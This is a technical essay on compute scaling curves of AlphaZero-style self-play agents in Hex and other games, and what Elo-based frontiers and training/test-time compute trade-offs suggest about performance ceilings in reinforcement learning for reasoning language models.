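# Compute scaling curves of self-play game agents, and what they suggest about ceilings in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

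## Self-play, Elo ratings and the different things a ceiling can mean

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself or recent copies of itself, with no human games to imitate. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go this way and beat a champion program in each. Researchers have since trained hundreds of smaller agents of the same design on simpler games and plotted their strength against the compute used to train them. For a few of those games, the plot runs from random moves to perfect play, so it shows the end of the learning curve.

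Language models that reason about mathematics and code also improve through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward. Their curves also start to flatten, and some researchers fit a ceiling to them. But no solver exists that could show how far these models are from the best possible performance when their curves flatten. Researchers have followed the game curves to the end, but whether those curves help interpret the unfinished ones depends on why each curve flattens, and a flat stretch looks much the same whatever the cause.

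### The AlphaZero loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which is built around a single neural network with two outputs. Given a board position, the network returns a list p of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a number v that estimates the game's outcome. Its weights start at random, so at first neither output is useful.

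Before each move, the program runs a tree search over possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring moves to which the network assigns high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value once, and the search averages that estimate into the value of every move along the path. After many simulations, the search converts its visit counts into a new list of move probabilities, π.

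The move probabilities that search produces are usually better than the network's own. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore call the search a "policy improvement operator" in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, their paper on AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Their trained Go network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search.

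The program plays both sides of a game by drawing its moves from π. The rules then supply a result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the proposed moves towards those selected by the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the next round of searches. This makes the searches stronger, so the moves they select are again better than the network's own proposals.

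Self-play also produces a usable training signal from the first game, because when two random players meet in a game without draws, one of them wins. Later, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so no one has to find exercises of the right difficulty, as they do for language models.

Training compute is all the computation used to produce the trained network, and in this loop nearly all of it goes into playing games. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports experiments with Connect Four and the five-in-a-row game Pentago, in which the network ran forwards about 2,000 times for every backward pass that changed its weights. The paper leaves out the backward passes and calculates compute as C = S · T · F · D,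 where S is the number of optimisation steps, T is the number of simulations per move, F is the computation needed for one evaluation, and D is the number of new positions generated per step. Language-model studies often count GPU-hours instead, so the horizontal axes of two plots may not measure the same thing.

Test-time compute is the compute an agent uses after training to choose a single move or produce a single answer. A game agent can use more of it by searching a larger tree, and a language model can use more by reasoning longer or trying the problem several times. A curve of performance against training compute is only interpretable if the experimenter states how much test-time compute each agent had.

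The compute frontier is the best performance that any agent in a study reached at each level of training compute. It can keep rising even though each training run levels off. This happened when Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks of many sizes on the connection game Hex.

### Elo ratings and playing strength

A win rate depends on the opponent, so comparisons among hundreds of agents need a rating. The Bradley-Terry model gives every player a positive number γ, its playing strength, and sets A's expected score against B (a win counts 1, a draw ½) at

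E = γA / (γA + γB).

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe this as a lottery in which each player holds γ tickets and one draw picks the winner. The odds in A's favour are γA to γB. An Elo rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, r = 400 log₁₀ γ. The odds then become 10 raised to the power (rA − rB)/400, and the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rB − rA)/400)).

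A 200-point Elo lead gives the stronger player odds of 10^0.5, or about 3.16 to 1, and an expected score of 3.16/4.16 = 76%. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1 and an expected score of 91%.

If Elo rises by c points with every tenfold increase in training compute C, then r = c log₁₀ C plus a constant. Dividing by 400 and undoing the logarithm gives γ ∝ C^(c/400). So when Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, playing strength follows a power law in compute with exponent α = c/400, as Neumann and Gros point out. An agent with twice its opponent's compute has 2^α times the strength. If Elo rises by 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, that agent wins about 67% of its games, and if it rises by 200 points, about 59%.

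The slope of 400 is also the rate of gain from repeated sampling. Suppose two equally skilled contestants make n and m independent attempts at the same task, and each submits their best. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first contestant wins with probability n/(n + m). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with strength equal to the number of attempts. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) use this in *When Agents Slow Down* to prove that repeated sampling gains exactly 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in test-time compute, whatever the distribution of scores. They then compared four coding agents against this rate on fourteen open-ended problems. Several of the agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase at small budgets, but in the pooled results all four had dropped below that rate by 100 million tokens. For training compute the comparison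 is only an analogy, since a training run does not consist of independent attempts, but it gives some sense of which slopes are steep.

Elo ratings are relative, which makes ceilings harder to interpret. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so ratings from different studies can't be compared unless the studies share an anchor. Jones could set perfect play at zero because a program that plays perfectly on small Hex boards already existed.

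Elo also assumes transitivity: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A will beat C as often as those two results imply. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption. In a round robin between players who always choose rock, always choose paper and always choose scissors, all three would receive the same rating, which predicts even games although every result is certain. Board-game agents violate the assumption less severely, but large rating gaps still depend heavily on it. The 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero and its bare network correspond to odds of over 200,000 to 1. No tournament of reasonable length could check this directly, so the gap has to be inferred from games against opponents of intermediate strength.

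Draws also distort the Elo scale. In a 100-game match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess compared with shogi or Go. When a chess curve flattens, this compression may be part of the cause, along with a real slowdown.

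### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reasoning models mostly learn by a simpler procedure, verifiable-reward RL, which *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made widely known. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. It writes several answers, and the checker gives each one a reward, typically 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Each training step in the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 problems with 16 answers each. The training program subtracts the average reward for a problem's 16 answers from each answer's reward, then adjusts the weights to make the words of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.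 The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct.

This procedure has no opponent that grows stronger, and in its ordinary form it has no tree search to find better answers than the model would have written. The model has to happen to produce a correct answer by itself. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey, identifies exploring a large space of responses under sparse rewards as the main difficulty of the method.

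The mathematics nevertheless resembles the game case. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyses an idealised update on a single problem. If ρ is the probability of a correct answer, each step multiplies the odds ρ/(1 − ρ) by a factor that depends on how strongly the update favours correct answers over wrong ones. Each step therefore adds to the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which Elo is built. A benchmark average mixes many problems at different stages, so its curve may not follow this pattern.

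### Five limits on improvement

Five limits can flatten a scaling curve. The measured cases, from small Hex boards to language models trained on mathematics, can be grouped by which limit caused the flattening.

The game itself sets the perfect-play ceiling. When two players alternate colours, neither can expect more than half the points against an opponent who plays perfectly. Once an agent plays perfectly, the tree search has no mistakes left to correct, so further self-play doesn't improve it. A solver, which computes the true value of a position, makes this ceiling easy to recognise. Neumann and Gros played their Connect Four agents against a solver and found the largest within 10 Elo points of it, so the curve flattened there because the agents were close to perfect play.

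A size ceiling is a limit on strength set by the network's number of parameters. The search may still find better moves than the network proposes, but a network with too few parameters cannot learn them, so its strength levels off however long it trains. Training a larger network by the same method tests whether size is the limit. The compute frontier matters because a plateau in one network does not show whether the frontier has levelled off too.

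A recipe ceiling is a limit set by the training method, so another method can take the same network further. Khatri and colleagues fitted a saturating curve to the pass rate of a model with 8 billion parameters and estimated its asymptote, A, the level the curve approaches as training compute grows without limit. When they computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Before anyone tried the change, 0.52 could have been mistaken for a limit of the model itself. The same mistake is possible with board games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that agents for the sowing game Oware became weaker as their networks grew beyond a certain size. Agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play could not have been the obstacle. A fitted asymptote is also uncertain because the fit is an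 approximation over a limited range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes explicit, in its proof of one such approximation, that the fitted upper level need not equal the reward that training would finally reach.

Sometimes a curve flattens because the measure is near the top of its range, even though the agent is still improving. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess programs playing against people. Any smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the win rate against humans can barely rise, although the engines keep getting stronger against one another. Pass rates have the same problem. Moving from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9, which is 382 points on the Elo scale. Moving from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11, or 417 points, but on a plot of pass rate, progress seems to have almost stopped. The right scale depends on the use. The difference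 between 99% and 99.9% matters to someone who needs a thousand correct steps in a row, but may not matter to someone who checks every answer by hand. A harder test will usually expose the problem. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models on chess puzzles and found that the easy puzzles made the strongest models appear to improve more slowly, so they measured rates of improvement on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. They also left the hardest group out of their overall pass rates, because the models rarely solved any of those.

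The last candidate is the starting model, which has no counterpart in AlphaZero because AlphaZero began from random weights. Verifiable-reward RL begins from a language model that has already learned to predict an enormous body of text. Shen and colleagues explain that it has to, because the space of possible answers is so large that a random model would almost never earn a reward. The starting model may then limit what RL can achieve, since RL can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. Researchers disagree about how binding this limit is. Some hold that RL mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do in several tries, while others hold that it combines old skills into new ones. Separating this limit from a recipe ceiling would require running the same RL from starting models with different amounts of pretraining, which Shen and colleagues could do with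 small chess models but describe as prohibitively expensive at the scale of the largest language models.

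## Hex: training compute from random play to perfect play

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. One of them always succeeds, because the only way to block every opposing chain is to complete your own. Hex therefore has no draws to compress its ratings, as they do in chess. The first player has a winning strategy on a board of any size, though finding it gets harder as the board grows. The rules are the same at every size, so an experimenter can make the game harder in small steps by changing only the board size.

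Jones trained roughly 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved about 2,800 snapshots of these agents during training and had the snapshots play one another, with 1,024 games per pair. For evenly matched snapshots, the score over 1,024 games has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 Elo points.

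Jones treated MoHex, a program from the University of Alberta, as the perfect player and set its Elo rating to zero, the top of the scale. Weaker agents have negative ratings. *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero* (Daliri, 2022) reports that the MoHex family has solved every opening on boards up to 9×9, which means proving which player wins. On the 10×10 board it has solved only two openings, and the search took several months on a machine with 24 processors. So 9×9 was the largest board on which the experiment could have a known endpoint. By default, MoHex plays with its solver off and chooses moves by tree search, so it doesn't prove every move. Daliri describes its play on the 8×8 board as near-perfect. A rating of zero therefore means "as strong as MoHex", which should be very close to perfect on these boards.

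### Single runs and the frontier

Each run's rating follows a rough S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. It stays at the level of random play for a while, climbs, and then plateaus. Networks with fewer neurons use less compute per move of self-play, so they get through more games with the same compute and rise above random play sooner, but larger networks plateau at a higher rating.

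The compute frontier joins the best results from all of these runs at each compute budget. The size of the best network grows with the budget. The frontier is flat at the level of random play, then rises in a nearly straight line, and flattens again at perfect play.

On the 9×9 board, a small network's curve flattens well below MoHex while larger networks trained the same way keep improving, so the small network has hit a size ceiling. At the top of the frontier, larger networks bring no further gain because the agents have caught up with MoHex and reached the perfect-play ceiling. The comparison varies network size much more than training method, so some of the small networks might have become stronger with better training.

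### The fitted frontier

Jones described the frontiers of all seven boards with one change-point model, a curve made of straight pieces that meet at corners. Let b be the length of the board's side and C the training compute in floating-point operations. The fit has two lines:

random play = 570 − 270b

incline = 510 log₁₀ C − 430b − 4,400

The predicted Elo rating follows the incline but can't fall below the random-play line or rise above zero. Five numbers are enough to describe all seven frontiers. On the incline, adding one row and one column to the board at a fixed compute budget lowers an agent's rating by 430 Elo points, and using ten times the compute raises it by 510.

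Perfect play begins where the incline reaches zero. Each increase in board size moves that point by 430/510 = 0.84 on the logarithmic axis, which multiplies compute by 10^0.84, or about 7. This matches the paper's statement that the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold with each board size. The table shows what the fit implies for four of the boards.

| Board | Gap between random and perfect play | Rise in compute from take-off to perfect play | Compute for perfect play, relative to 3×3 |
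|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 240 Elo | 3-fold | 1 |
| 5×5 | 780 Elo | 34-fold | 49 |
| 7×7 | 1,320 Elo | 390-fold | 2,400 |
| 9×9 | 1,860 Elo | 4,400-fold | 115,000 |

Take-off here means the point where the frontier first rises above random play. On the 3×3 board, an agent needs only about three times the take-off compute to play perfectly, so that board is of little use for estimating the slope. Most of the evidence for a long, straight incline comes from the larger boards.

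Jones rounds the slope to 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. Doubling compute then adds 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150 points, which gives odds of 10^(150/400), or 2.4 to 1, and a win rate of 70%. Jones also gives a rule that is easier to remember, that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. The difference is small for one doubling but accumulates over many. A two-thirds win rate corresponds to a slope of 400, which would give a climb of about 1,460 points over the 4,400-fold range of compute on the 9×9 board, compared with 1,860 in the fit.

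A slope of 500 means playing strength grows as compute to the power 1.25. Neumann and Gros put the exponent for the same data at roughly 1.3, more than twice the 0.55 they measured for Connect Four and Pentago. They don't know why, but the games differ, and Neumann and Gros varied only the width of their networks, while Jones varied width and depth together.

The exact coefficients also depend on this implementation. Jones has acknowledged that the study's code miscalculates a constant used in the tree search, and warns that this bug probably affects the results. It may not change the shape of the frontier, but it is a reason not to treat 510 or 430 as properties of Hex.

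### Figures that do not agree

Two other numbers in the paper's text conflict with the fitted coefficients. According to the text, each one-step increase in board size raises take-off compute fourfold and widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 Elo. Take-off is where the incline meets the random-play line, so under the coefficients each step moves it by (430 − 270)/510 = 0.31 on the logarithmic axis, which about doubles the compute. The coefficients also imply that the gap widens by 270 Elo per step. The latest version of the paper, dated 15 April 2021, still contains both sets of figures.

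The text's numbers are also inconsistent with one another, so rounding can't explain this. If the incline has the same slope on every board, the gap in Elo equals the slope times the logarithm of the ratio between perfect-play compute and take-off compute. If each increase in board size multiplies perfect-play compute by 7 and take-off compute by 4, the ratio grows by a factor of 7/4. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, the gap then widens by only about 120 points. For the gap to widen by 500 points, the ratio would have to grow tenfold with each increase in board size. If perfect-play compute grows only sevenfold, take-off compute would have to be multiplied by 0.7. Agents would then begin to improve with less compute on larger boards, which contradicts the text's fourfold rise.

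For the gap, the fitted value of 270 is more plausible than 500, because ratings on the 9×9 board span about 2,000 points. Starting with the 240-point gap on the 3×3 board and adding 270 for each of the six steps up to 9×9 gives 1,860. Adding 500 per step would give 3,240.

No similar check is available for take-off. Real runs leave random play gradually, whereas the model has a sharp corner, so a value read from the plotted curves could differ from the fitted one. That may explain the factor of 4, but this is a guess. Between 3×3 and 9×9, a factor of 4 per step in board size multiplies take-off compute by about 4,100, while the fitted factor multiplies it by about 76. The take-off figure is therefore unsettled for anyone using the study to estimate when learning becomes visible in a harder game. The text and coefficients do agree on the sevenfold rise for perfect play.

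### Checking the ratings for non-transitivity

The 1,860-point gap on the 9×9 board means odds of about 45,000 to 1. A random player would win an expected 0.02 games out of 1,024 against a perfect player, which is too few to measure the gap directly, so the figure is accurate only if Hex agents are roughly transitive. If each generation of agents had only learned to exploit the one before, the ratings could have climbed steadily while play against a strong outsider improved much less.

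Jones tested for this by rating agents only on their games against the top agent and refitting the model. The incline became somewhat steeper, at about 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. On that estimate, the exponent is 1.5, and an agent trained with twice its opponent's compute wins about 74% of games.

This is good evidence that the steady climb is not an artefact of the rating pool, but the slope is uncertain by nearly a fifth, depending on which games are used to calculate it. Games against a single strong opponent are also little use for ranking weak agents. An agent 1,200 points below the top should win about one game in 1,000, and anything weaker will usually score zero. On the 9×9 board, such games can rank agents over roughly the upper two thirds of the range, but ratings below that still depend on games against intermediate players.

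The position of the ceiling depends less on transitivity than the slope does, because some of the agents played MoHex directly. If an agent matches MoHex in those games, there is no need to infer this from a chain of results against other opponents.

### A toy model of the incline

Jones suggests an analogy to explain why strength follows a power law in compute. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. As in repeated sampling, a player with twice as many draws as its opponent has the highest number two thirds of the time. An agent may similarly collect a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, with the better strategy winning the game. Jones says the resemblance might be a coincidence and suggests looking for it in other games.

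In this model, strength is proportional to the number of draws, so the exponent is exactly 1. That fits the rounded win rate of two thirds but not the measured slope, which gives an exponent between 1.25 and 1.3, or 1.5 in games against the top agent. The analogy holds only if doubling compute multiplies the pool of strategies by about 2.4. Training might do that if what an agent has already learned helps it find new strategies, but then the extra gain would come from learning rather than random draws.

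The toy model also lacks a ceiling. As long as no two draws are equal, the player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time at every scale, even if all the numbers lie between 0 and 1. In Hex, the advantage disappears once both agents play perfectly. The model could reproduce this if a small share of the draws tied for the highest possible value. Extra draws would help almost as much as before while players rarely held one of these top values, but would make almost no difference once both players nearly always did. This would explain how a frontier can run nearly straight and then bend within a short range of compute.

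In later work, Neumann and Gros examine a different explanation based on Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank. They found that the positions AlphaZero agents encounter follow this law, which is known to arise from the branching structure of a game. According to a theory developed for language models, performance follows a power law when a network learns common skills before rare ones. Unlike the toy model, this explanation connects the curve to what the network learns, but neither yet predicts the slope measured in Hex.

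### Predicting larger boards from smaller ones

The study's main result is that the model, when fitted only to smaller boards, accurately predicted the frontiers measured on larger ones. The error fell roughly exponentially as Jones included more board sizes in the fit. This improvement is expected from the table above, since the smallest boards contain so little of the incline.

By the fitted coefficients, perfect play on the 9×9 board takes about 49 times as much compute as on 7×7, so a researcher with only enough compute for the smaller board can forecast results on the larger one. The regularity is surprising given how fast the game grows. If every cell can be empty, black or white, a 9×9 board has 3^17 (about 130 million) times as many arrangements as an 8×8 board, though many could never occur in a real game, yet the compute needed for perfect play rises only sevenfold. Much of what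 a network learns about one position must carry over to others, and most of the arrangements never matter in competent play.

An extrapolation of this kind needs a series of problems that differ in one respect and get harder in even steps. Hex provides this through board size, which is partly why Jones chose the game, but a collection of mathematics problems has no obvious equivalent. Even in Hex, the forecast can be verified only over a limited range. The same coefficients imply that perfect play on 11×11, a usual tournament size, would take about 49 times as much training compute as on 9×9, and perfect play on 19×19 roughly 270 million times as much. No solver could confirm that an agent trained with that much compute played perfectly.

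### How close to optimal the best agents are

An agent with a rating near zero scores about as well as MoHex, but it may still make losing moves. In *Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined four of Jones's 9×9 agents, having each play Black against MoHex. Black moves first and can always force a win, so an agent that loses as Black must have made at least one losing move. With a search of 64 nodes per move, three of the agents won 92% of these games and the fourth won 77%.

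Such errors barely affect Elo ratings. Suppose an agent wins 92% of its games as Black and none as White, because MoHex makes no mistakes when it moves first. The agent scores 46% overall, which puts it only about 27 points below MoHex. The agent that lost nearly a quarter of its games as Black had the second-highest rating of the four. Lovering and colleagues list all four just below MoHex, at −0.345 to −0.400. These figures appear to be natural logarithms of odds, in which case they correspond to about 60 to 70 Elo points. On a frontier that spans nearly 2,000 points, a gap that small counts as reaching perfect play, but not for someone who needs the agent never to lose a won position.

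Some of the odd moves these agents make are harmless. In about a quarter of the relevant tests, the fully trained agents placed a stone on a cell that could no longer affect the outcome. Lovering and colleagues had an agent play on from one won position 100 times, and in 49 of those games it took more moves than it needed. Training gives +1 for a win however long it takes, so self-play doesn't teach agents to finish quickly. In such positions the network values nearly every move at above 0.98, which leaves the search little basis for preferring one move over another. "Perfect play" here means keeping the win, even if it takes more moves than necessary.

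A more serious gap can appear in positions that self-play rarely reaches. Daliri trained separate AlphaZero agents on 6×6 and 8×8 boards with OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open-source game research library. Daliri then assembled 200 test positions for the smaller board and 500 for the larger, and used MoHex's solver to find the winning moves in each. The test measured how often an agent chose a winning move. On 6×6, the agent trained by ordinary self-play peaked at 85% with Black to move and 89% with White to move. By the end of training, these rates had fallen to 77% and 80%.

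Daliri attributes this to the way self-play explores. The search concentrates on moves that already look good, so the agent gets little training on positions that follow a bad move and may fail to exploit the mistake. To fix this, Daliri began training games with one, two or three forced moves, including moves the agent would not have chosen. With all other settings unchanged, these agents peaked at 95% to 100%. The ordinary agent had therefore reached a recipe ceiling on a board small enough to solve completely. Forced openings also helped on 8×8, but no agent got more than 76% of the positions right within 200 training steps.

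These scores probably understate how well the agents play in ordinary games. Daliri chose positions that had few winning moves and took the solver a long time, trained on a modest budget, and did not test how closely the scores track results in full games. The scores also can't be compared with the ratings from the larger study, because the agents are different. But they do reveal errors that a tournament can miss. Jones's tournament includes many weak snapshots that make strange moves, but a weak player is likely to blunder again a few moves later, so a stronger agent rarely loses because of a wrong reply. MoHex would punish the wrong reply but seldom makes the strange move. Finding the remaining errors takes an opponent that plays a bad move on purpose and then plays perfectly, or a solver that can check positions one at a time.

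## Hex and reasoning models: exchanging training compute for test-time compute

The agents on the Hex frontier were all rated while searching 64 nodes per move, the same number they used in training. A node is a position that the search adds to its tree, and each one requires roughly one network evaluation. An agent can search a different number of nodes after training, so Jones rated a selection of the 9×9 snapshots again with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, leaving their weights unchanged. With one node, the agent plays directly from the network's move probabilities.

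In Hex, Jones measured how much search a given amount of extra training replaces. Reasoning models offer a similar choice between more reinforcement learning and longer answers.

### The exchange rate in Hex

A single snapshot's Elo rating follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of its search size, so larger searches make it substantially stronger until the gains shrink. For the best snapshots, perfect play sets the limit. Weaker ones may level off partly because of how the search chooses which moves to examine. Jones set the constant that controls exploration to about 1/16, compared with 2 in earlier work, so the search relies more on the values it has already found and may not return to a good move that looked bad at first. The experiment doesn't separate these causes of the plateau.

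Jones then asked which combinations of training and test-time compute reach a given rating. On logarithmic axes, the combinations for each rating lie roughly on a straight line. An agent trained with ten times the compute needs about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute to reach the same rating, until the search is down to a single node. Since log₁₀ 15 is 1.18, an agent with k times the training compute can divide its test-time compute by about k^1.18 and play equally well.

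Suppose a snapshot needs 64 nodes per move to reach some rating. With ten times the training compute, a network of the same size needs 64/15, or about 4 nodes, to reach the same rating. At about 34 times the original training compute, it needs only one node, which is the minimum. After that, more training can make the agent stronger but can't reduce the search any further. With only about one sixth of the original training compute, the network needs 512 nodes to reach the same rating.

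The rate also implies how much Elo additional search adds. Ten times the training compute adds 510 Elo on the fitted incline, so fifteen times the search should add about the same, or roughly 430 Elo per tenfold increase. That is close to the 400 that Jones's toy model of random draws would give, though the resemblance may be chance. The estimate combines two separate fits, and both depend on a search whose constant the code miscalculates.

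The result surprised Jones, who had thought that improving play took much less compute at test time than in training, and did not expect one kind of compute to substitute for the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network over the whole distribution of positions that might come up. This explains why the absolute amounts differ so much, since a few dozen extra evaluations can improve play as much as a much longer training run, but it doesn't explain why the factor is 15.

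### When extra training pays for itself

The exchange rate compares multiples of training and test-time compute, so it doesn't give the total compute used. The developer trains the agent once but runs search on every move, so the better choice depends on how much the agent will play. If training takes T units of compute, each move takes c and the agent makes N moves, the total is T + Nc.

Jones reports that a network with two layers of 512 neurons can reach perfect play on the 9×9 board and needs about 500,000 operations per evaluation. This illustrative calculation assumes that raising the training budget from 10^16 to 10^17 operations, the most Jones allowed on this board, reduces the search per move from 64 nodes to 4.3. Each move would then use about 2 million operations instead of 32 million. The extra training uses 9 × 10^16 operations, so the smaller search would take about 3 billion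 moves to save that much compute. One player makes at most 41 moves in a 9×9 game, so that is more than 70 million games. Jones's entire tournament, over all board sizes, had about 700 million games, but only around 500,000 per snapshot.

The break-even point depends less on these assumptions than it seems to. If nearly all training compute goes into self-play with 64-node searches, the extra training consists of about 2.8 billion moves. Each move in later use saves 14/15 of the compute used for one of those training moves. The savings therefore match the extra training compute after about 3 billion moves in use, about 7% more than the extra training contained, however much compute one evaluation takes. More training makes sense for an agent that will play for years on millions of phones, but an agent built for a single match should search more instead.

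The exchange rate also determines which split between training and test-time compute minimizes the total, T + Nc. Along a line of equal strength, c is proportional to T^(−1.18). Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives T = 1.18 Nc, so at the minimum, training takes a little over half of the compute. This holds only within the range Jones tested and while the search uses more than one node.

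### Larger networks or larger searches

When the limit is thinking time per move, a larger network judges positions better but has time to evaluate fewer of them. Neumann and Gros tested this tradeoff in Connect Four by giving agents that had trained until they stopped improving the same test-time compute. The more compute a network needed per evaluation, the fewer search steps it got, so the smallest agents could search up to a hundred times as many steps as the largest.

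Among the smaller networks, strength still rose with size at every budget, because better judgement more than made up for the lost search. The largest networks fell below this trend because they had too little compute left for search, and with a larger budget the drop began at a larger network size. The best network for a given time limit is therefore smaller than the best network without one. On a plot of strength against size, the drop could be mistaken for a size ceiling. At the largest budgets, strength followed a power law in network size over almost the whole range, with a much smaller exponent than when every agent searched 300 steps.

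Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, asked whether the gain from a larger search is predictable. They took the Hex curve for one snapshot, with two layers of 128 neurons, fitted the points for smaller searches and compared the extrapolation with the points they had held back. Their formula joins power laws smoothly. With one change of slope, or "break", it reads

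y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f),

where y is the performance, here the Elo rating, x is the search size and a is the level the curve approaches as x grows without limit. The break lies at x = d, c₁ sets the change of slope, and f sets how gradual it is.

The extrapolation was accurate, but for only one curve. This is still better evidence than a close fit, because a formula with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve. Caballero and colleagues also show where such forecasts fail. When they modelled how a network learns four-digit addition, performance changed slope sharply at about 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest of the curve only with points from at least 720. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed points from about 415. A fitted limit for search or training holds only if no further sharp break lies beyond the data.

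They report that the Hex search takes about 4.12 million operations per node, eight times the figure Jones gives for a network four times as wide. If their network receives one input per cell for each colour, it has roughly 65,000 weights, and 64 evaluations would take about 4.1 million operations. Their figure may therefore be for a whole 64-node search. This would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape.

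### OpenAI's o1 curves

Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed trade-offs between training and inference compute for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2023, before the current reasoning models existed. Later accounts of the survey differ. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a one-for-one exchange, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) cites the survey and Jones for a steeper rate, at which 100 times the training compute has roughly the same effect as 1,000 times the inference compute. Jones's figure doesn't support this rate. He found that 10 times the training compute matches 15 times the inference compute, so 100 times the training compute would match 225 times the inference compute.

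Reasoning models brought the subject wider attention. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, contains two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One chart plots accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer. In both, the points rise in a fairly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, but OpenAI left the numbers off that axis.

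Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that charts with a logarithmic compute axis make progress look less compute-intensive than it is, because equal steps in accuracy require exponentially growing amounts of compute. The Hex frontier has the same kind of axis, so a logarithmic scale alone doesn't show that a method scales badly. The important factors are the slope and which kind of compute, training or test-time, the developer has to spend repeatedly.

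Ord estimated both slopes. Relative numbers in a later version of the o1 charts confirm that each chart covers about a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. The training slope is about half the test-time slope, so reinforcement learning compute must grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Ord summarizes this by saying that 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute improves accuracy about as much as 3 times as much test-time compute, and 10,000 times as much improves it about as much as 100 times as much test-time compute.

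The ratio is still about two to one when the gains are converted from percentages to Elo. Moving from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, which is 482 Elo points. Moving from 33% to 66% multiplies them by about 4, or 238 points. The slopes themselves can't be compared with those in Hex, because the Hex slopes measure success against opponents and these measure success on problems.

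Ord checked the estimate against later models. A chart of o1 and its successor, o3, shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) to match o1's performance. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. That would fit a further tenfold increase, but OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning it used for GPT-5, so this comparison can't test the rate independently.

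### Comparing the exchange rates

| Case | Increase in training | Test-time compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, measured by Jones | 10-fold, self-play | about 15-fold |
| 2023 survey, as described in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 2023 survey and Hex, as cited by Ord | 10-fold | about 32-fold |
| OpenAI's reasoning models, estimated by Ord | 10-fold, reinforcement learning only | about 3-fold |

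Ord's estimate is the only one in the table for reinforcement learning on language models, and it rests on one company's charts. The models may also differ in ways other than the amount of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, says the scaling data is limited and notes that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. If the cost does fall quickly, saving tokens is worth less each year, and a developer who trains longer to save them has less time to recover the cost of the extra training.

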